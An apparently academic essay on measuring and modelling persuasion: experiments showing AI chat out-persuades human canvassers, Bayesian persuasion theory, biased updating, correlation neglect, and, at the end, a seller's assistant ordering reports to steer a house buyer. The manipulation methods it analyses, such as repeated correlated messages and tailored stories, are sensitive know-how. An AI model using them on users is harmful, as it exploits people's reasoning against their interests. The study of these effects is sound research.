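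### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue, chatted with a language model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statements again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, and told each model which position to argue for. They measured the effect as the difference in final agreement between participants who chatted with a model and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, and two versions of GPT-4o moved them by 8.6 and 11.8.

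They also compared the conversations with a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. The effect of a conversation with GPT-4.5 was only 3.6 points larger than that of the message, so the message alone produced about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. One month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues added human persuaders as a baseline in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, AI systems and humans argued for ten positions on UK policy, while the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how much more the AI systems raised agreement than each alternative did.

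| Alternative to the AI persuader | AI's advantage (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Neutral chat | about 13 |
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| AI limited to human message length and writing speed | 4.2 |

Which row applies depends on what the AI would replace. The extra effect would be about 6 points per conversation if a campaign used AI in place of its canvassers, and about 13 points if the AI reached people whom nobody would otherwise have contacted. Hackenburg and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how often AI persuasion replaces other persuasion.

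In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Participants made this decision only once, so the only possible baseline was the control group's average donation.

The effects on attitudes faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 answered. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. They also found no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

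Hackenburg and colleagues cite two other experiments, both on conspiracy theories. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that dialogues with an AI reduced belief in such theories, and that the reduction still held two months later. In 2026, Costello and other colleagues reported that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

### The persuasion rate

When the outcome is a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to vote, economists often report a persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, define it as

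*f* = 100 × (*y*_T − *y*_C) / (*e*_T − *e*_C) × 1 / (1 − *y*₀)

Here *y*_T and *y*_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups that make the choice, *e*_T and *e*_C are the shares that received the message, and *y*₀ is the share that would make the choice if there were no message. Researchers usually use *y*_C to estimate *y*₀.

Suppose 30 percent of a control group agrees with a policy, and 44 percent agrees in a group where everyone heard an argument for it. The difference is 14 points, and 70 percent of people did not already agree, so the persuasion rate is 14/70, or 20 percent. If only half the treatment group had heard the argument, the same difference would imply a rate of 40 percent. In one of the field experiments that DellaVigna and Gentzkow review, door-to-door canvassing in New Haven raised turnout from 44.8 to 47.2 percent. Canvassers reached only 27.9 percent of the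 households they were meant to visit, so the 2.4-point increase implies a persuasion rate of 15.6 percent.

The adjustment for people who already agree also matters when measuring AI persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who already agreed had less room to move. They also report that 48 percent of initial opponents supported the position after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. These figures count everyone who switched, so to get a persuasion rate we would have to allow for opponents who would have switched after a neutral chat.

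A rate of 20 percent means that the argument converted a fifth of the people who would otherwise have disagreed, but only if it put off nobody who would have agreed. Suppose that, out of 100 people, it won over 21 of the 70 who would have disagreed and lost 7 of the 30 who would have agreed. Agreement would rise from 30 to 44 percent, and the rate would still be 20 percent, but the argument would have converted 30 percent of those who would have disagreed. *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) concludes that the commonly used measure does not, in general, estimate the causal rate of persuasion for any group of people.

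The persuasion rate also depends on people's priors, as DellaVigna and Gentzkow acknowledge. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor's investigation has a persuasion rate of 60 percent when the judge's prior is 0.3. If her prior were 0.5, she would convict everyone by default, and the rate would be undefined because there would be nobody left to persuade.

### What an average shift shows about updating

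People who move 10 points towards an AI's position could still be Bayesians. A Bayesian expects no change in belief on average, but that average covers both the cases in which the claim is true and those in which it is false. In an experiment on one issue, the claim is either true for all participants or false for all of them.

The prosecutor's investigation always returns "guilty" when the defendant is guilty, so the judge's average posterior in that case is 0.5. When he is innocent, she sees that message 3/7 of the time, and her average posterior is 3/7 × 0.5 = 0.214. Only the average over both states, 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.214, equals her prior of 0.3. If a thousand perfectly Bayesian judges each saw a separate run of this investigation into the same guilty defendant, their average belief in his guilt would rise by 0.2.

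We can calculate the size of this shift for any signal. Let *p* be an accurate prior and *v* the expected squared shift in belief. Then

average posterior when the claim is true = *p* + *v*/*p*

average posterior when the claim is false = *p* − *v*/(1 − *p*)

The first line follows from Bayes' rule, by which the posterior *q* after a message equals *p* times the probability of that message when the claim is true, divided by the message's overall probability. The average of *q* when the claim is true is therefore the overall average of *q*² divided by *p*. The overall average of *q*² is *p*² + *v*, so the result is *p* + *v*/*p*. In the courtroom, *v* is 0.06, so the average posterior is 0.3 + 0.2 when the claim is true and 0.3 − 0.086 when it is false.

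An average shift over many issues is harder to explain this way, but the issues may not be a fair sample. In the 2026 experiments, the elite debaters chose the ten positions they expected to argue most persuasively. If there were good arguments for those positions that most participants had not heard, Bayesians who did not know how the positions were chosen would also have moved towards those positions on average.

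Another obstacle is that the participants rated their agreement instead of stating probabilities, and Bayes plausibility limits only probabilities. If the judge rated her agreement with "convict him" as 0 when she preferred to acquit and 100 when she preferred to convict, the prosecutor's investigation would raise her average rating from 0 to 60.

An average rise in belief in false claims would be stronger evidence. The second formula implies that a Bayesian's belief in a false claim should fall or stay the same on average. This holds even if her prior is inaccurate, as long as she understands the signal and the claim can be false in only one way. If language models raise average belief in false conspiracy theories, the most likely explanations are that people misjudge how the model selects its arguments or that they do not update by Bayes' rule. The 2024 result requires neither explanation,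 because belief in conspiracy theories fell.

The 2026 experiments provide some evidence that people misjudge the arguments. Participants' sense that their partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A Bayesian who can't check individual claims would also respond to them equally, but she would trust all of them less if she knew the persuader did not care whether they were true. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, so participants could hardly have known the signal.

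We could also remove the evidence altogether, for example with a writing assistant that completes a user's sentences in favour of one side, whatever the facts are. If the user knows this, the suggestions have a likelihood ratio of one, so a Bayesian would stay at her prior. A single issue would then be enough to test for Bayesian updating, because any average difference in belief from a control group would count against it, whether the claim was true or false.

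The fading of the effects is also hard to reconcile with the model. A Bayesian's belief at the end of a conversation is her best forecast of what she will believe in ten months, so she should not expect it to drift back. One obvious reason people's beliefs do drift back is forgetting, which the model leaves out. Later evidence might also have gone against most of the ten positions, and the follow-up cannot separate these explanations.

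### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, propose a test of Bayesian updating that needs only a record of someone's stated probabilities. They define movement as the sum of squared changes in her belief. They measure her uncertainty at belief π as π(1 − π), which is highest when π is one half and zero when she is certain. Uncertainty reduction is her starting uncertainty minus her final uncertainty. For a Bayesian with an accurate prior, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction, whatever evidence she sees.

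The proof takes one line of algebra. When a belief changes from π to π′,

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

A Bayesian's expected π′ is π, so the right-hand side is zero on average.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and considers whether both will land heads. Her belief starts at 1/4. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 1/2 and then goes to either 0 or 1, a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4. For the prosecutor's investigation, expected movement and expected uncertainty reduction are both 0.06.

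The test detects the overreacting judge, who moves from 0.3 to 0.5 on evidence that should take her only to 0.4. She sees that evidence 75 percent of the time, and the other 25 percent of the time she learns that the defendant is innocent. Her average movement is 0.0525, which is more than the average fall in her uncertainty, 0.0225.

A single person's record can sometimes be enough to suggest that she isn't updating as a Bayesian. If a Bayesian starts at one half, her total movement, the sum of the squared changes in her belief, has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding 2.69. Eleven swings between 0.25 and 0.75 would pass that limit. Low movement isn't evidence against Bayesian updating, because a Bayesian can become confident through many tiny steps with almost no total movement.

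Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20 percent more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified. If a forecaster's beliefs moved a lot on one question, they tended to move a lot on others. In prices from a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

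Researchers would have to redesign persuasion experiments to use this test. Participants would have to state probabilities, because Augenblick and Rabin show that we can't limit how far a person's expectation of a quantity may move unless we know how uncertain she is about it. The experiment would also need many claims, with true and false ones in roughly the proportions participants expect. If the judge saw only guilty defendants, her movement would be 0.04 while her uncertainty rose by 0.04, so she would fail the test despite updating perfectly.

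The test also cannot detect a systematic shift in beliefs when the prior π is one half, because 2π − 1 is then zero. If an AI raised everyone's belief from 0.5 to 0.75, whatever the claim, movement would exactly equal uncertainty reduction. The test therefore fails for people who start undecided, who are natural subjects for a persuasion experiment.

### Regressing belief change on the prior

Another test checks whether the prior predicts the change in belief. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit the line

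posterior − prior = β₀ + β₁ × prior

to many pairs of beliefs. The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁. For a Bayesian whose expected change is zero at every prior, it should be zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

They ran the test on language models' own reasoning, with no human participants and nobody trying to persuade the models. Six models considered forecasting questions, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether to accept papers at a machine-learning conference. Another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores on the test. Scores averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for the Reddit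 opinions. At a score of 0.103, a belief of 0.8 rises by about 0.06 more per step than a belief of 0.2 does.

Telling the models to think critically barely helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it. When two copies of a model debated each other, 12 of the 18 scores on the forecasting questions were negative, but none was statistically significant.

On the forecasting questions, scores further from zero went with less accurate final forecasts. This counts against the possibility that positive scores came from good reasoning, which would push high beliefs up and low beliefs down if a model's first answers were too cautious.

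The Martingale Score is closely related to the test of movement against uncertainty. If the priors average one half, excess movement per step equals −2 × β₁ × the variance of the priors. A positive score therefore corresponds to too little movement. The language models seem to err in the opposite direction from the human forecasters, who moved too much.

The score doesn't measure the most obvious effect of persuasion, a uniform shift in belief. If an AI raised every participant's belief by 0.1, the slope would be zero and the whole shift would appear in the intercept, β₀. Researchers would have to report both the slope and the intercept.

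Errors in measuring the prior also bias the score. Suppose a participant's true prior is 0.6 but she reports 0.7. Her measured prior is too high by 0.1 and her measured change is too low by 0.1, so the error creates a negative relationship between them. If the errors are independent of everything else and have variance σ², then in a large sample

measured score = (true score × *V* − σ²) / (*V* + σ²)

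where *V* is the variance of the true priors. If true priors have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the errors one of 0.1, a group of perfect Bayesians would score −0.14. A group with a true score of 0.1 would score −0.05, so the error would hide the entrenchment completely.

The same error makes movement look excessive. If the judge's reported prior had an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, her measured movement would rise from 0.06 to 0.07 and her measured uncertainty reduction would fall from 0.06 to 0.05, so her beliefs would appear to move 40 percent too much. Augenblick and Rabin find that realistic errors are too small to explain the 20 percent excess movement in their forecasters' beliefs, but such errors matter more when a single conversation changes beliefs only slightly.

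The positive scores that He and colleagues found could come from errors that depend on later steps, but not from independent errors, which lower the score. The judging model, GPT-4o, received all the steps of an argument at once, with instructions to score each step using only that step and the earlier ones. If the conclusion still influenced its score for the beginning, the measured prior would already contain part of the later change, and even a Bayesian reasoner would get a positive score. Other models and two human raters largely agreed with GPT-4o, but judges who had all seen the conclusion could share this error.

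With human participants, researchers could reduce the bias by asking for the prior twice. They would use one answer as the prior in the regression and subtract the other from the posterior to get the change. If the errors in the two answers are independent, the −σ² in the formula disappears, and the remaining error only shrinks the score towards zero. The two questions would have to be far enough apart that people do not repeat their first answer from memory.

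## What if people do not update by Bayes' rule?

The forecasters in Augenblick and Rabin's data changed their beliefs more than Bayesians would, while the language models in He and colleagues' study updated too little. Such errors can help or hurt a sender. A judge who gives each report slightly too little weight is harder for the prosecutor to exploit than a Bayesian judge, but one who mistakes ten copies of the same report for ten separate reports will convict almost everyone.

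### Distorted posteriors

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang 2020) shows that many errors in updating have a common form. When the correct posterior after a message is ν, the receiver ends up at D(ν) instead, where the distortion function D is a fixed rule that may depend on her prior but not on the rest of the signal. An updating rule has this form exactly when her new belief depends only on how the message's probability varies from state to state, and not on the message's wording or the other messages she could have received.

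If no two correct posteriors lead her to the same belief, we can work backwards from her belief to the correct posterior. The correct posteriors must average to the prior, so her own beliefs satisfy a distorted version of Bayes plausibility:

Σ D⁻¹(μ) τ(μ) = μ₀

The sender can still find his best signal with the concave closure. He plots his payoff against the correct posterior, but calculates that payoff from the action the receiver takes at her distorted belief.

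A conservative judge updates too little, keeping some weight on her prior. If that weight is one fifth, her posterior is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8ν, where ν is the correct posterior. She reaches the 0.5 needed to convict only when ν is at least 0.55, so the prosecutor can get at most 0.3/0.55, or 54.5 percent, of defendants convicted. Her posteriors still average to her prior because she shrinks every shift by the same proportion, so checking only her average belief would not reveal the error.

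Base-rate neglect works in the prosecutor's favour. People who show it give too little weight to how common something was before the evidence arrived, and de Clippel and Zhang cite studies that found it in real judges. The usual formula, from the economist David Grether, puts an exponent on each part of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = (prior odds)ᵅ × (likelihood ratio)ᵝ

Bayes' rule sets both exponents, α and β, to one. Someone with α below one neglects base rates, and someone with β above one reads too much into the evidence. If α is one half and β is one, the judge treats her prior odds of 3/7 as √(3/7), or about 0.65, and the prosecutor can incriminate 65 percent of the innocent. If α is zero, she starts from even odds however few defendants are guilty, and he can get everyone convicted.

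| Judge | Correct probability of guilt at which she convicts | Highest conviction rate | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.50 | 60% | 70 |
| Keeps 1/5 of her weight on the prior | 0.55 | 54.5% | 75.5 |
| Keeps 5/7 of her weight on the prior | 1.00 | 30% | 100 |
| Gives the prior odds half weight (α = 1/2) | 0.40 | 76% | 54 |
| Ignores the prior odds (α = 0) | 0.30 | 100% | 30 |

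The judge who keeps five sevenths of her weight on the prior does best, because only proof convinces her and the prosecutor has to reveal the truth. If she put any more weight on the prior, even proof would leave her belief in guilt below 0.5 and she would acquit everyone. De Clippel and Zhang find a similar pattern for a consumer biased against a product. Up to a point, the bias makes her better off, because the firm has to recommend the product to fewer people it does not suit.

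A prosecutor will also hold back if he merely fears that the judge will make errors. Suppose he thinks her belief could be up to 0.05 above or below the correct posterior. To be sure of a conviction, he must aim for a correct posterior of 0.55, so he treats her like the conservative judge even though she may be perfectly Bayesian.

### Messages with no content

A Bayesian who receives a message that is equally likely in every state stays at her prior, but a biased receiver may not. If the judge ignores base rates and the prosecutor gives her an uninformative report, her belief in guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and she convicts. The prosecutor can therefore reach the 100 percent in the table without any investigation. With α at one half, the same report would raise her belief to 0.40.

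An empty report can also move a judge who is drawn towards a favourite conclusion. De Clippel and Zhang describe receivers whose posterior always lies between the correct one and some fixed reference belief. If the judge puts two fifths of her weight on a reference belief of 0.9, an empty report moves her from her prior of 0.3 to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. The conservative judge is the special case in which the reference belief is the prior, so empty reports do not move her.

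For these receivers, the belief before any message and the belief after an empty one are different baselines. An empty report appears to persuade the judge who ignores base rates if we measure its effect from her prior, but it has no effect if we measure from her belief after an empty message. The second baseline therefore isolates the influence of evidence. Experimenters can estimate it by giving a control group a message without relevant content, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did with a neutral chat.

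A vague report can also be more persuasive than a detailed one. Suppose three suspects, A, B and C, are equally likely to be guilty, and the judge squares every likelihood. One detailed report clears C and leaves A and B equally likely, and another clears B and leaves A and C equally likely. After either report, she gives A a probability of 1/2. If a vaguer report reveals only that one of these two findings came back, the correct probabilities for A, B and C are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, but squaring them and rescaling gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The vaguer report makes her more confident that A is guilty than either detailed report would.

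If the receiver is Bayesian, a sender can merge all the messages that lead her to the same action without changing what she does. De Clippel and Zhang show that with three or more states, this fails for most distortion functions. With two states, as in the courtroom example, merging works whenever stronger evidence of guilt gives the judge a higher belief in guilt.

### Is a biased receiver easier to exploit?

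The table of judges ranks updating rules for one prosecutor in one kind of trial, but no such ranking holds in general. De Clippel and Zhang prove that for any two different rules with invertible distortion functions, there is a decision problem in which the sender does better against the first and another in which he does better against the second. Bayes' rule is in this class, so no other rule in it is always easier or always harder to exploit than Bayes' rule.

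The proof uses a receiver who takes the sender's preferred action only at one exact belief. Two different updating rules lead her to that belief from different correct posteriors. When she takes the action, the state in which the sender profits from it is therefore more likely under one rule than under the other, and we can choose his payoffs so that he gains under the first rule and loses under the second.

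De Clippel and Zhang also give a more natural example. A manager can assign a new project to Abe, to Bob or to nobody, and the project is equally likely to be good or bad. Abe investigates it for her. He gains 1 if he runs a good project and loses 2 if he runs a bad one. Bob magnifies both profits and losses, so the manager picks him once she is more than 80 percent sure that the project is good, and Abe must keep her belief from going above 0.8. If she is Bayesian, he brings her belief to 0.8 with probability 5/8 and otherwise proves the project bad. His average payoff is then 0.25. If she instead puts a tenth of her weight on the prior and the rest on the correct posterior, he can raise the correct posterior to 0.83 before her own belief reaches 0.8. He can therefore give her better information without losing the job, and his average payoff rises to 0.30.

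Abe cares whether the project is good. But a sender who wants the same action in every state, like the prosecutor, can never gain when the receiver updates more conservatively, because that only shrinks the set of beliefs the sender can produce.

Some researchers have begun to use these updating rules to train AI systems. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) cite the no-ranking result and argue that simulated people should differ in how they update. They divided transcripts of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into pieces of evidence, and had language models play the court with an updating rule in their instructions. DeepSeek-V3.1 first saw the evidence that most favoured the prosecution. After that round, it convicted in 56 percent of cases when told to follow Bayes'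 rule, 7 percent when told to stay close to a reference belief, and 88 percent when told to overreact.

Small models followed the rules less reliably, but reinforcement learning cut the average error of three small models by 26.5 percent on parameter values outside their training range. Cheng and colleagues also trained small models as persuaders. Those that practised against a mixture of receivers changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than those that practised only against Bayesian receivers.

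That gain is evidence that a persuader benefits from practice against varied receivers, but all the receivers were language models. The no-ranking theorem also supports the training method less than it might seem to, because it allows the sender to have any goal. The prosecution in these trials wants a conviction in every state, and we can rank some of the rules for senders like that.

### Counting the same evidence repeatedly

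The judges so far give a message the wrong weight but understand where it came from. When several messages arrive, the receiver must also decide how they are related. Someone who treats messages from the same source as independent shows correlation neglect. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) analyze how a sender can influence such a person.

Let μᵢ(ω) be the probability of state ω that message *i* would justify if it were the only one. After *m* messages, the receiver's belief in ω is proportional to

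μ₁(ω) × μ₂(ω) × … × μₘ(ω) ÷ μ₀(ω)^(*m* − 1)

Every μᵢ already includes the prior, so the division ensures that the prior is counted only once. With two states, the formula amounts to multiplying the prior odds by all the likelihood ratios, which would be correct if the messages were independent. Like the naive chatbot user, she applies Bayes' rule to the wrong account of how her messages arise.

Suppose the prosecutor writes one report and has *m* experts each submit a copy. If it incriminates all the guilty and a share *b* of the innocent, its likelihood ratio is 1/*b*, and the judge multiplies her odds by this ratio *m* times. She convicts as long as *b* is at most (3/7)^(1/*m*). For any prior *p* below one half, his best conviction rate is

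*p* + (1 − *p*) × [*p*/(1 − *p*)]^(1/*m*)

| Copies | Share of the innocent incriminated | Convictions | True probability of guilt when she convicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 65% | 76% | 40% |
| 3 | 75% | 83% | 36% |
| 10 | 92% | 94% | 32% |

A judge who knew that the ten reports were copies would end up at 32 percent, barely above her prior, and acquit. A judge who mistakes two copies for independent reports convicts at the same rate as one who halves the weight of her prior odds, because doubling the weight of the evidence and halving the weight of the prior both lead to even odds at the same strength of evidence.

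Repeating a message helps the sender only up to a point if he wants to mislead the judge about both guilty and innocent defendants. Suppose the two are equally common, and the sender wants her to put the probability of guilt at 2/3 or more when the defendant is innocent and at 1/3 or less when the defendant is guilty. He can succeed a third of the time with one message and 41 percent of the time with two copies. He can't succeed more than half the time with any number of copies, because any message that points to guilt must be more common when the defendant is guilty.

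The saboteur does better if he plans how the witnesses disagree. Suppose there are ten, and each is right 60 percent of the time. When the defendant is guilty, all ten call him guilty with probability 1/3, and exactly four do so with probability 2/3. Each witness is still right 60 percent of the time, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6. But the judge thinks the witnesses are independent, so when four call him guilty and six call him innocent, she puts the probability of guilt at 31 percent. The saboteur uses the mirror image for innocent defendants, so he misleads her two thirds of the time. A Bayesian who understood the signal could hold false beliefs this strong at most a third of the time. With this particular signal she would never be wrong, because each split of the witnesses occurs in only one of the two states.

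Levy and colleagues prove that this kind of manipulation has no upper limit. The sender can pick any target belief for each state, even the opposite of the truth. As the number of messages grows, the probability that the receiver ends up arbitrarily close to the target for the true state approaches one. Each message is almost uninformative on its own. But the receiver treats the messages as independent and expects a large number of them to match their known frequencies closely, so a slight departure from those frequencies can convince her of nearly anything.

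The theorem assumes finitely many states and a shared prior that rules none of them out. The sender must be able to commit to a joint rule for an unlimited number of messages, and the receiver must understand each message separately but see no connection between them. For the sender's payoff to approach the highest he could get by choosing the receiver's beliefs freely, both parties' payoffs must also vary continuously with her action, and her best action can jump at only finitely many beliefs. Where it jumps, nearby beliefs must lead to actions close to the one the sender wants.

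Levy and colleagues call their analysis a worst case. A real audience may suspect that some of its sources are connected, and a real sender can send only a limited number of messages. But the table shows that a prosecutor needs very few copies to do serious damage. Correlation neglect also falls outside de Clippel and Zhang's class, because the receiver's error depends on how the messages are linked. Still, a sender facing correlation neglect never does worse than he would against a Bayesian, since he can always send a single message.

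### New interpretations of known facts

A persuader can also change a belief without producing any evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a persuader and a receiver who have seen the same facts. He offers an interpretation, which specifies how likely those facts were in each state. She has a default interpretation *d* of her own and replaces it with his, *m*, if his makes the facts *h* at least as probable, given her prior:

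Σ π_m(*h* | ω) μ₀(ω) ≥ Σ π_d(*h* | ω) μ₀(ω)

She then updates by Bayes' rule, using whichever interpretation she has adopted.

In one example, an investor is evaluating an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. He initially considers every success rate equally likely. If one rate governs all five companies, the next has a 57 percent chance of success. The entrepreneur tells him that this time is different and only the last three count, which raises the chance to 80 percent. He accepts her story because it gives her record a probability of 8.3 percent, compared with 1.7 percent under the single-rate view. He would accept it even if the single-rate view were correct.

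The receiver's prior still limits the persuader. Under Bayes' rule, her posterior for a claim can be at most her prior divided by the probability that the interpretation gives to the facts. She accepts only interpretations that fit at least as well as her own, so

highest posterior ≤ prior ÷ probability of the facts under her default interpretation

Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe an investor who thinks 20 percent of funds are good and expects 35 percent of funds to earn high returns. After a fund has a year of high returns, he puts the chance that it is good at 43 percent. A broker can raise this to at most 0.20/0.35, or 57 percent.

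By this formula, a persuader can move beliefs further when the facts are more surprising. In the earlier example, the fibre turns up twice as often when the defendant is guilty, so on her own reading the judge moves from 0.3 to 0.46 and acquits. If she thinks such fibres turn up for 80 percent of the guilty and 40 percent of the innocent, she would expect one in 52 percent of trials, and the prosecutor can raise her belief in guilt to at most 0.58. If the figures are 40 and 20 percent, she would expect one in only 26 percent of trials, and he can convince her that the fibre proves guilt, as long as she will consider any interpretation. A Bayesian who kept her own interpretation would reach 0.46 in both cases.

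The persuader gains still more if he can prepare several stories. In Aina's *Tailored Stories*, he offers them before anyone knows what the evidence will be. Suppose the judge thinks a test is worthless and equally likely to come back positive or negative. The prosecutor offers two stories. In the first, all the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent test positive, and the rest test negative. The second reverses these results. A positive result has a probability of 60 percent under the first story and 40 percent under the second, so she adopts the first, and her belief in guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.5. After a negative result she adopts the second, and her belief again rises to 0.5. She therefore convicts everyone, and her average belief has risen from 0.3 to 0.5 because of a test she considered worthless.

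Competition among persuaders tends to pull beliefs back to the prior. An interpretation fits the facts best if it implies that they were bound to happen in every state, but then the facts give no evidence about which state is the true one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that rival persuaders push towards such interpretations, so the receiver learns too little from facts that should change her mind.

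Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion on the receiver's welfare into an information component and a framing component. The first is what she would gain by replacing her default interpretation with the true one. The second is what she then gains or loses by replacing the true interpretation with the persuader's. If her default was already true, only the framing component remains, and persuasion harms her on average. These results assume that she cannot invent interpretations herself and does not discount an interpretation because of who offers it. They report that their main results still hold when receivers are more sceptical of biased persuaders.

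### Which uses of the prior survive

The prior has been the receiver's starting point, the average of her posteriors and the source of limits on the sender. These uses can fail separately. In the table, *p* is her prior for a claim and *q* is the belief the sender wants her to hold.

| Receiver | Belief without the sender | Average posterior | Limit on the sender | Can listening harm her on average? |
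|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Prior | Prior | Reaches *q* with probability at most *p*/*q* | No |
| Conservative | Prior | Prior | Stricter than *p*/*q* | No |
| Neglects base rates | Prior | Can differ from the prior | Looser than *p*/*q*, and can disappear | Yes |
| Neglects correlation | Prior | Can differ from the prior | Depends on the number of messages | Yes |
| Adopts the best-fitting story | Her own reading of the facts | Can differ from the prior | *p* divided by how probable she found the facts | Yes |

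For the last receiver, the prior is the wrong baseline. The judge who has seen the fibre would hold a belief of 0.46 if the prosecutor kept quiet, so a story that raises it to 0.58 has moved her by 0.12. Measured from her prior of 0.3, the story's effect would appear to be 0.28, but 0.16 of that comes from the fibre.

The table also applies only if we know which error the receiver makes. If we knew her distortion function, we could convert her stated beliefs into correct posteriors and apply the usual limits to them. In practice, one person may make several errors at once, and someone for whom attention takes effort may look biased when she has only read less.

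### Laboratory tests

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested the model on 384 New York University undergraduates in 24 sessions. Each pair of sender and receiver had an urn with one red ball and two blue ones, so the prior for red was 1/3. The computer drew a ball, and the receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly. The sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Before the draw, the sender chose a public rule that set how often each colour would produce each message. After seeing the ball, the sender could privately revise the rule. The degree of commitment was the probability that the message came from the original rule rather than the revised one, and it was 20, 80 or 100 percent, depending on the session.

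With full commitment and freedom to send any message, the game is the prosecutor's problem. The sender should report red for every red ball and half of the blue ones, and a Bayesian receiver would then guess red two thirds of the time. In other sessions, senders could withhold the colour but not misreport it. Fréchette and colleagues measured how informative the communication was by the correlation between the colour of the ball and the guess. The theory predicts these correlations:

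| Degree of commitment | Sender may misreport | Sender may only withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Commitment should therefore make communication more informative when senders can lie and less informative when they cannot, and it did in the last ten of the 25 rounds. The senders' choices also changed in the direction the theory predicts. At 80 percent commitment, senders who could lie chose public rules that would have given a Bayesian receiver a correlation of 0.43, while their private revisions would have given her only 0.02. When senders could only withhold the colour, their public rules would have given her 0.83 and their revisions 0.99. The predicted strategies imply 0.60 and 0.71 for the public rules, so senders revealed less than predicted when they could lie and more than predicted when they could not.

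A similar gap appeared under full commitment, where the two versions should have been equally informative. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of it to senders who behaved as though they had no commitment, and who would therefore reveal everything when they could not lie but nothing useful when they could.

Many receivers did not update as Bayesians, although stronger evidence generally made them more willing to guess red. Everyone could see what was in the urn, so an unknown prior could not explain these errors, though it often could outside the laboratory. A guess shows only whether a receiver's belief is above or below one half, so guesses do little to distinguish one distortion function from another. Fréchette and colleagues conclude that receivers' non-Bayesian updating cannot explain the gap between the two versions.

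Earlier experiments used simpler tasks. Nguyen (2017) let senders pick from a short menu of rules, and many chose the best one given how receivers actually behaved. Aristidou and colleagues (2019) found that senders came close to the predicted strategy on average, and that they gained more from receivers by giving them information than by paying them. Au and Li (2018) had senders choose the posteriors directly, so receivers did not have to update. Behavior still departed from the standard theory, so mistakes with Bayes' rule cannot be the only cause.

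## What if the influence works through attention?

People often have more evidence than they have time to read. An assistant that decides what comes first can influence what they learn without hiding or distorting anything. Measuring distance from the prior can miss this influence completely, because one report may move a reader's beliefs just as far as another.

### Two questions and time for one

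Suppose a woman is thinking of buying a house and wants to know whether it has damp and whether the council plans a main road behind it. The questions are independent, and she gives each problem a probability of 0.3. An assistant sends her two reports, each of which would settle one question. She has time to read only one, and she opens whichever comes first.

Either report gives her 0.88 bits of information about its own question and none about the other. The choice between them may still matter a lot to her. Suppose the house is worth $20,000 more to her than its price if it has neither problem. Damp would lower that value by $5,000, and the road would lower it by $40,000.

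| Report she reads | Information gained | Total expected shift from her priors | Chance that she buys | Her expected gain from the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 bits | 0 | 100% | $6,500 |
| Damp | 0.88 bits | 0.42 | 100% | $6,500 |
| Road | 0.88 bits | 0.42 | 70% | $12,950 |

The damp report can't change her decision, because at her prior for the road the house is worth buying even if it certainly has damp. A seller's assistant would therefore put the damp report first. Compared with acting on her prior, reading it doesn't change what she does or make her better off, so even the two measures that together detected the prosecutor's influence would miss the assistant's.

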